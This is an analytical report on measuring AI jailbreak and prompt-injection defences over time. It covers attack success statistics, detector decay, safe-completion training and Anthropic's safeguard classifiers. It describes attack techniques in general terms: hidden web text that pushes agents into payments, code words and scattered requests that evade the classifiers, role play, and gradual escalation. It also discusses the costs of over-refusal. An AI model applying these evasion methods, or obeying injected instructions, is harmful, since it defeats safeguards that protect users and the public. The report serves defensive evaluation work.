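In the screen and mouse test, the attacker succeeded in 0.54 percent of tries overall, but all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded about 7.5 percent of the time in that scenario and never in 2,600 tries across the other 13.

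To see why, suppose each try has a 1 percent chance of success on half of all targets and no chance on the other half. The average is still 0.5 percent, but 200 tries on every target would break only 43 percent of them, and no number of tries could break more than half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the general pattern. On a single target, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over many targets, it can shrink much more slowly if enough of them are very hard to break.

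A high average success rate per attempt does not guarantee that an attacker will eventually succeed. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt to control Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface worked 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

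A red team that reports 10,000 attempts may also have tested only a few ideas. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same one many times.

Learning has the opposite effect, since an attacker who works out why one attempt failed is more likely to succeed on the next. The language model that Nasr and colleagues trained to attack did badly at first but much better after a few rounds. The contestants in Dziemian's study showed no such trend as a group, and their successes rose roughly in proportion to their attempts. The formula is therefore a rough guide to one attacker repeating one kind of attack on one target, and evaluators should not apply it to an average over many targets.

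Anthropic's results also show progress against attackers who adapt. In the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03 percent for Opus 4.8 to 0.56 percent for Opus 5. But the attacking program had learned on earlier models, so the test may somewhat overstate Opus 5's safety. In the browsing test, Anthropic's strongest safeguards stopped all 1,290 attempts, though the attacker had only ten tries per scenario.

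### When an attack is worth developing

Whether anyone makes 200 tries depends on what they can gain. Suppose an attack costs C to develop and earns an average of v from each of N targets. It is worth developing if:

N × v > C

If an attack costs $10,000 to develop and earns $50 per target, it needs more than 200 targets to make a profit. A defence that protects 150 targets may go unbroken for years because breaking it would lose money. Once it protects 5,000, the same attack would bring in $250,000.

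Adoption therefore attracts attackers, and an early evaluation cannot detect this because it takes place while N is small. If 10,000 organisations might use the defence and each counts as one target, the attack becomes profitable once 2 percent of them adopt the defence. In practice the change would be more gradual, since some attackers have lower costs than others.

A defence that sometimes fails can still deter attackers. If it cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 10%, an attacker who wants 200 successes needs 2,000 targets instead of 200. This matters most for attacks sent once to many people, because the attacker may not get a second try at any of them.

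An attack can also have more targets than any one product has customers. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. An attacker can develop such a strategy once and use it on every product where it works. And once someone publishes an attack, as happened with the old DeepSeek jailbreak, other attackers can use it with almost no effort.

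The model assumes that attackers want money and need many victims. It does not apply to someone seeking help with a biological weapon, who needs to break only one AI model and may place enormous value on doing so. Hobbyists and researchers also break defences out of interest or for reputation, however widely the defences are used.

Criminals have traditionally looked for flaws in the most widely used software. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that language models will change this by finding thousands of easy flaws in products that have only thousands of users. They also expect attackers to tailor attacks to individual victims, which could raise the gain from each victim. If the cost in the example fell to $1,000 and the gain per target rose to $100, an attacker would need only ten targets to break even.

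As people have started using AI agents, attackers have started targeting them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. By October, another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails designed to fool both people and their AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). Security companies have an interest in publicising such threats, and these discoveries do not show how often the attacks succeed.

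### The attacks people actually face

Many researchers accept that unlimited attackers are the wrong standard for everyday risk. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught. Dziemian and colleagues let contestants read the agent's whole conversation before attacking, and describe their results as an upper bound that does not show how often attacks happen in the real world. Nasr and colleagues criticize filters but still think they are worth using to block unsophisticated attacks.

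The best evidence for this view is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026), which searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Two smaller sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, 95 percent of which followed one of 54 templates. Many were not criminal. About 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, and about 3,000 were meant to identify AI bots.

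Most of these attackers did not seem to be adapting. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection in that copy.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They presented each page in four formats and asked the model to summarise it, for a total of 5,200 trials.

| Type of model | Trials | Followed the injection |
|---|---|---|
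| Small open models | 1,200 | 4.2% |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 0.6% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| Closed models | 800 | 0.6% |

These rates are far below the 90 percent that Nasr and colleagues reached against most defences, but some attacks failed for reasons other than the model resisting them. About 13 percent of trials ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model. When the researchers reduced pages to plain text, errors almost disappeared and the attack success rate rose to 3.9 percent overall and 8 percent for small models. The trials also covered only summaries, so they do not show what would happen with an agent that could spend money or send emails.

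The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases based on known attacks, so their search, like a static test, would have missed attacks with new or disguised wording. They also cite a Google analysis that found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

B(later), as defined in the first section, is an average over the attacks that adopters face, so neither a list of old attacks nor the strongest attack anyone can find gives a good estimate of it. Suppose 99 percent of attacks are copies of old attacks that work 1 percent of the time, and the other 1 percent are skilled attacks that work 95 percent of the time. The overall success rate is only 1.9 percent, but almost half of the successful attacks are skilled. A static test would miss nearly all of those, and they may do the most damage.

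The share of skilled attacks will probably grow, because AI agents like the automated red-teamer in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) are taking over the search for weaknesses. This makes skilled attacks cheaper, so attackers need fewer targets to recover their costs.

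## Refusal training and jailbreak detectors as attacks change

A jailbreak's success rate depends on when someone invented the attack and when a developer built the model. The table uses hypothetical figures to show what might happen over two years.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 60% | 10% |
| New attacks | 85% | 45% |

One evaluator tries the old attacks on the old and new models, sees the success rate fall from 60 to 10 percent, and concludes that safety training has improved. Another tries the old and new attacks on the old model, sees the rate rise from 60 to 85 percent, and concludes that the defence has decayed. Both are right, but neither has measured how often the new attacks work on the new model, which is 45 percent of the time. This rate can't be calculated from the other three figures, because they don't show whether the developer fixed the weakness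 behind the old attacks or only taught the model to recognise the attacks' wording.

### A detector that nobody updated

The decay is easiest to see in jailbreak detectors, which check a prompt before the main model answers it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and tested it on the rest. It missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later.

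This change looks small or large depending on how it is measured. If every jailbreak would have worked without the detector, its benefit fell only from 99.8 to 94.5 percentage points, but about 27 times as many jailbreaks were getting through. The increase happened without anyone attacking this detector, since the people who wrote the jailbreaks were trying to get past chatbots such as ChatGPT.

As a remedy, Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week. They used the current detector to label that week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, added these labels to the training data as if they were all correct, and trained a new detector. With the false alarm rate held at 0.1 percent, or one harmless request in a thousand, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent. Retraining on the true labels, which would require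 people to check every prompt, did no better.

The detector can improve by learning from its own guesses because these jailbreaks changed slowly. Next week's version of a jailbreak usually looks enough like this week's for the detector to recognise it, and training on the new version prepares the detector for the one after that. If a jailbreak changes too much in one step, the detector labels it harmless and then learns to let it through.

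How well the remedy works also depends on how carefully someone applies it. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining on the detector's own labels | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Never | 3.1% |
| One month | Weekly | 0.2% |
| One week | Never | 4.5% |
| One week | Weekly | 2.7% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.4% |
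| One week | Every two months | 4.5% |

A company that started with a week of data and retrained every two months would have gained nothing, even though it used the same method.

Weekly retraining also did little against unfamiliar kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two automated attack methods that were not in their data, and it caught only 10 and 14 percent of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. For such cases, they built a second system that takes a prompt that got a harmful answer and replaces the harmful request with each of ten others. If enough of these also get harmful answers, the prompt probably contains a universal jailbreak. This system caught 51 and 79 percent of the same prompts. It can't stop a new jailbreak the first time, because it acts only after a harmful answer, but it can find examples for the detector's next round of training.

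The 0.3 percent figure has other limits. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from a simulation based on 76 jailbreaks from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers drew ten a day, favouring those with many or rapidly increasing votes, but they could not know how often people used each one. They included only reusable, single-message jailbreaks written by hand.

They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who did know could try different wordings until one got through, as the adaptive attacks in the previous section did, and the weekly retraining might then teach the detector that this wording was harmless. The study is good evidence of how quickly a detector goes out of date when nobody is trying to beat it, but attackers who adapt to the detector could make this happen much faster.

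### Three versions of GPT-3.5

Results are more encouraging when old attacks are tried on newer models. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and tested 55 of them, from the largest families of similar prompts, on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 released during 2023.

| Version | Harmful request alone | With a jailbreak, average | With the most effective jailbreak |
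|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

On the November version, 39 of the 55 jailbreak prompts (71 percent) had success rates below 10 percent. But the model answered plain harmful requests as often as before, so it had not become more careful in general. (The rate for plain requests is high partly because the list of forbidden topics included things like legal advice and political campaigning.) Adding a jailbreak to a request now made the model much less likely to answer it.

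The November version refused to answer "what is the result of 1 + 1" when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. If so, it seems the safeguard was triggered by the jailbreak's wording, regardless of the user's request.

Rewording the prompts, for example by translating them into Chinese and back or by adding typos, raised the average success rate from 10.3 percent to as much as 38.8 percent, and the most effective prompt's rate from 47.7 percent to as much as 85.7 percent. Beating the original rate usually took fewer than ten attempts. The model had improved by 58 points since March when measured with the old prompts, but by only about 30 points, still a substantial improvement, when measured with lightly edited versions of them.

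### What a patch costs harmless users

Refusing to add 1 and 1 when the request follows a jailbreak prompt does little harm, because few people ask for arithmetic that way. A safeguard that reacts to wording causes more trouble when harmless requests are worded like jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks of that period asked the model to play a character, and so do many people who want help with a story or a game.

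Even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people, because harmless requests vastly outnumber jailbreaks. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, and a developer makes a filter stricter, so that it blocks 95 percent of jailbreaks instead of 90 percent, and 2 percent of harmless prompts instead of 1 percent. Out of a million prompts, the stricter filter blocks 50 more jailbreaks and 9,990 more harmless prompts, or about 200 for each extra jailbreak. Piet and colleagues therefore evaluated their detectors at very low false alarm rates.

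On a test that counts only successful attacks, this change would look like pure progress, and a developer that relaxes a filter to please legitimate users may appear to have made its model less safe. SecureBio's repeated tests showed that over-refusal can change within weeks, so anyone comparing attack success rates from different dates also needs the over-refusal rates.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

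GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but *SoK*, published in May 2026, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, running 13 attacks on ten models. Grouping its results by year gives a version of the table at the start of this section with real data. Each figure is an average over attacks and models.

| | Two models from 2023 | Four models from 2024 | Four models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks from 2023 | 69% | 42% | 36% |
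| Eight attacks from 2024 and 2025 | 55% | 45% | 36% |

Each row shows that newer models resisted attacks better. The columns show almost no decay in resistance between the older and newer attacks, and the newer attacks actually did worse on the oldest models. Attackers may still have improved. Researchers publish attacks for many reasons, such as that an attack needs few resources to run or exploits a new kind of weakness, so the average published attack need not get stronger each year, whereas a real attacker would use whichever one worked best.

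Measured by the most effective attack on each model, the models improved much less. The average success rate was 59.2 percent on GPT-3.5 and 23.2 percent on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the most effective attack succeeded 95 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 79.5 percent on Claude. The most effective attack on Claude was ReNeLLM, which dates from 2023. For each of the ten models, at least one attack worked on 64 percent or more of the requests.

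Newer models were not always safer. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, had the lowest average at 16.8 percent. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3, from 2025, averaged 61.8 percent, slightly worse than GPT-3.5. The 36 percent for 2025 is an average of Qwen3 and three models between 23 and 35 percent, so a different choice of models could have made the year look much better or worse.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks on 12 GPT and Llama models and found a similar trend, which was clearest among models from the same family. However, some small models resisted attacks only because they could not follow the complicated instructions. A more capable successor would lose this protection and might look less safe even if its refusal training was just as good.

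Several attacks also did much worse than their inventors had reported. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the original harmful question. Attacks that rewrite or break up a request often turn it into a milder one, and a less strict judge may count an answer to that as a success. Early evaluations of attacks can therefore overstate their success too, and it is easy to mistake the lower success rates found under stricter judging for progress by defenders.

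### A newer model that did worse

The models in *SoK* are all more than a year old. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is a more recent comparison. It tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5.1. It used the same requests for all three models and two types of attack: an automated search that keeps rewriting a request, and a single attempt to persuade the model, for example by claiming a professional reason for asking.

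| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search, success over all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Search, success when the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, success over all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, success when the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Across both attacks, the success rate fell from 5.8 percent on Opus 4.8 to 2.7 percent on Fable 5, then rose to 8.2 percent on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. An organisation that relied on Fable 5's results when it switched to Fable 5.1 would have expected about a third of the successful attacks it got.

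Fable 5's advantage against the search came almost entirely from giving no reply more often. When it did reply, the attack worked about as often as on Opus 4.8. Not answering a harmful request is a success for refusal training, but a developer can also get this result by making a model generally more reluctant to answer, and the study did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. General reluctance is a harder explanation to apply to the difference in persuasion, which remains large among the attempts that got a reply.

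Some of the decline may be due to the testers using a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. They have not rerun the Fable 5 tests with that attacker, and they are more confident in the direction of the difference than in its size. The change in Fable 5.1 was also mixed, since the search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent.

### When nothing changed but the test

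Comparing results from different years also requires the same judge. Keyword matching, which many early studies used, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no typical refusal phrase. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), attacks written in less common languages succeeded 96.0 percent of the time by keyword matching, but 2.7 percent of the time when another language model judged the answers. If an early evaluation had used keyword matching and a later one a model judge, the attacks would seem to have almost stopped working, even if the model under attack were the same.

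Huang and colleagues tested eight existing methods of judging jailbreaks on 330 answers that people had labelled, excluding obvious refusals, which are easy to score. The methods' agreement with the human labels ranged from 29 to 81 percent, compared with 97 percent for Huang's own method. Using one judge for every model and attack removes much of the problem of disagreement between judges, so the trends within *SoK* and *JailMeter* are more trustworthy than a comparison of figures from separate papers.

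The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before users talk to it, can also change how well an attack works. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks against seven open-weight models with their default settings, then tested the same attacks after giving the models ordinary system prompts describing different personalities. In one case, telling Llama 2 to be conscientious raised an attack's success rate from 2 to 58 percent. In another, a personality prompt lowered the rate on Llama 3.1 from 54 to 2 percent.

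No personality was consistently safe or dangerous. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities made the attack work better than the default settings did. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request under every system prompt, so testing only plain requests would not have revealed the problem. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may vary less with the system prompt. But companies that build products on someone else's model write their own system prompts, and an early evaluation normally covers only the default.

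### From refusals to safe partial answers

Refusal training has changed as well. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to explain their refusals and suggest safer alternatives instead of just declining.

OpenAI adopted such an approach, called safe-completions, for GPT-5 in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. It refused the one that sounded malicious and fully answered the other. Refusal training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent, which an attacker can disguise.

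The new method, called safe completion, judges the model's answer instead. During training, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and another for safety, s. The reward is:

r = h × s

Suppose someone asks a risky question, and the reward for an answer is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A detailed answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.1. A general overview without dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview. A refusal that points to something useful can also score well. OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal if the user clearly intends harm.

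Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of the same model that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers saw pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, taken from real ChatGPT use.

| | Refusal training | Safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
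| Comparisons in which the answer was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness rose substantially in both comparisons, so the new training probably caused much of the gain. Its effect on safety was smaller and varied with the type of request. In a separate test on about 9,000 prompts, scored by another model, safe completion made answers to ambiguous requests safer but had little effect on openly malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the researchers think the extra failures were mostly less serious. GPT-5 Thinking was 10 points safer than o3 on malicious requests, but most of that improvement must have come from something other than safe completion.

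The newer models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. An attack success rate that treats all unsafe answers alike would not show this difference.

This is a better early evaluation than most, because it used requests from real users and included a comparison that isolates the method. But OpenAI tested its own technique, mostly on ordinary traffic from people who had no reason to study it. An attacker might start with the permitted overview and ask for a little more detail each time. Yuan and colleagues describe this kind of escalation as a known tactic, but their main results do not measure how well safe completion resists it. (Users of open-weight models can remove either kind of training.)

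The change also makes old scoring methods less reliable. A harmless overview usually contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching would count it as a successful jailbreak. A harmful answer can also be mistaken for a refusal. The testers of Fable 5.1 read a sample of answers that all five of their judging models had marked as harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or a lesson on safety, then gave the attacker the harmful information anyway. A person who read only the first few lines would have counted these as refusals.

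## Safeguard classifiers from prototype to wide release, 2025 to 2026

Most safety techniques have only one careful evaluation, or several on systems too different to compare. Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, have a longer record. Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype, opened a revised version to the public, put the classifiers into its products, then redesigned them and extended them to new topics. In June 2026, the US government restricted a model that relied on them, after researchers at another company found a way around its safeguards.

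### Written rules and invented examples

Constitutional classifiers are named for their constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The rules for allowed content matter because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might block all chemistry.

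The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describes how the researchers turned the rules into training data. A language model with no safety training wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generated new attacks. The researchers added ordinary harmless requests and trained two classifiers on the combined data.

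The input classifier checks the user's message. The output classifier checks the answer while the main model is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The researchers trained it on the beginnings of many answers, each labelled by whether the full answer was harmful. The main model still has its own refusal training, so an attacker has to get past that as well as both classifiers.

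### A prototype too strict to use

For the first evaluation, Anthropic invited 405 testers through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. Over two months, the 183 who were active tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This was a much harder test than a fixed list of old attacks because the testers knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000, and most could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had been detailed enough.

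No tester found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five questions, and the best tester obtained them for six across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. In practice the steps aren't independent, and an attacker could fill some gaps from other sources.

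The researchers estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the headline is the low end of this range. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours is compatible with a true rate as high as about one per 1,600 hours, since testers would still have a 5 percent chance of finding none at that rate.

The bigger problem was that the prototype was too strict to sell, because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

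Anthropic therefore built a revised version with a longer list of allowed content, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. This version had much smaller drawbacks, but its evaluation was also different.

| | Prototype | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attacks | 183 people over two months | About 10,000 machine-generated prompts |
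| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without the classifiers |
| Extra computing | Too much for practical use | 23.7% |

The thousands of hours of testing and the 0.38-point figure come from two different systems. Sharma and colleagues say that the testers never targeted the improved classifiers. The 0.38-point figure was also low partly because it covered a narrower topic. When the researchers applied the new method to all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly blocked about 1.74 percent of Claude.ai traffic, over four times as much.

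The measured benefit also depended heavily on which attacks the researchers used. The prototype's classifiers lowered the success rate of machine-generated prompts by 81.6 percentage points. When the researchers replayed a sample of the human testers' prompts, the reduction was only 13.5 points, from 14 percent on a model with ordinary safety training to 0.5 percent with the classifiers. The human prompts probably failed so often on the ordinary model because testers had softened their questions to get past the classifiers, and the softened questions often produced nothing harmful. In both tests the classifiers stopped about 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, so the relative reduction would have been the better figure to carry over from one test to the other.

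One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a mistake in the surrounding software, which let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The classifier had worked as intended, but an organisation that adopted it and made the same mistake would have had much less protection.

### A week open to the public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a version of its safeguard classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons questions. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all eight questions, which were of increasing difficulty. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges.

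Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline because it gave the model parts of the answer. The other two got the model to answer every question, but not with a single method general enough to count as universal. They used approaches such as coded text, role play and harmless substitutes for suspicious words. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

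If the challenge had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could have reported a second test with no universal jailbreak. The late successes are unsurprising, since people were learning about a fixed target and Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day.

The defence may have been equally strong in both tests, even though the first found no universal jailbreaks and the second found one. If the true rate had been one per 3,700 hours throughout, the original testers would still have had about a 28 percent chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Equal protection would be impressive, because the later version refused far fewer harmless requests.

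The conditions were also easier for attackers than real life in two ways. An automatic grader told participants almost immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and blocked the methods those users found. But the public had only a week, and real attackers can take as long as they like.

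### What a year of further testing found

Anthropic first used the classifiers in a product in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter precautions described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic aimed to stop only universal jailbreaks for the four kinds of weapon. It did not promise to stop narrower jailbreaks, and expected people to find new ones.

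*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further paid testing of the 2025 design. In 695,000 attempts, testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Four of the 13 were universal jailbreaks, which got answers to all eight questions. That is one universal jailbreak per 174,000 attempts, compared with one in just over 300,000 in the public challenge. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the challenge predicted the later result fairly well.

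The testers reported that the four discoveries took an average of 27 hours each. That average leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it doesn't show how long a typical attacker would need.

Many of the successful attacks exploited the fact that the two classifiers worked separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in code words that a classifier checking only the answer could not interpret. These disguises also made the model less useful. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one disguise and to 32 percent with another. The difference between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers might find disguises that reduced performance even less.

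### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads each request and its answer together. Reading them together makes code words easier to recognise. Testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often, but the new classifier cost 50 percent more to run than the two it replaced.

To save money, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier reads everything and sends anything suspicious to the expensive one. Only the expensive classifier can refuse, so the cheap one can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much to run and sends on about 10 percent of traffic, so the total cost is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43 percent of what it would cost to run the expensive classifier on everything.

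The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic, which brings the total down from 43 percent to about 5.5 percent, an eightfold saving. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two raw scores:

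final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone because they make somewhat different mistakes. The mistakes of two ordinary classifiers overlapped more, and combining them helped less.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
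|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic measured the refusal rate by running the system silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

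The improvements are real, but the published comparisons make them sound larger than they were for Anthropic's customers. The fortyfold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any design in the table. Relative to the 2025 design, the reduction is a little under thirtyfold. Anthropic also reports 87 percent fewer refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38 percent rate from early 2025. By the time of the comparison, the 2025 design refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic, and the new rate is about a third lower than that.

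The evidence for better protection is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have expected about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence, because testers would have had a 32 percent chance of finding none in that many attempts at the old rate. The tests also used different main models, and some used different questions and rewards, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

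Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that no single jailbreak from the paid programme got the version with two classifiers in sequence to answer all the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's clean result therefore had not predicted how the system would do against stronger attackers, and the final version's clean result came from the same kind of programme.

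In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) reported that AISI had developed an automated attack that worked against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed this.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with classifiers that extended beyond weapons to cyberattacks, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier was triggered, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A small group of organisations working on cyber defence got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

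Before the release, participants in an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

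The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* describes it as a way of getting Fable 5 to search for security flaws in software, which the safeguards were supposed to block. The government worried that attackers could use the model's unusual skill at this. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer.

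Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration. It also trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

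Anthropic's reply makes a persuasive case that this jailbreak did little harm, since an attacker gains little by getting code from Fable 5 if eight weaker models will write the same code. The reply is less convincing on whether the safeguard worked. Anthropic says in a later post that it allows much of the search for software flaws because defenders need it, but blocks the automatic writing of exploits, and Amazon's researchers had obtained an exploit. Anthropic also made the comparison with other models itself, although it says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

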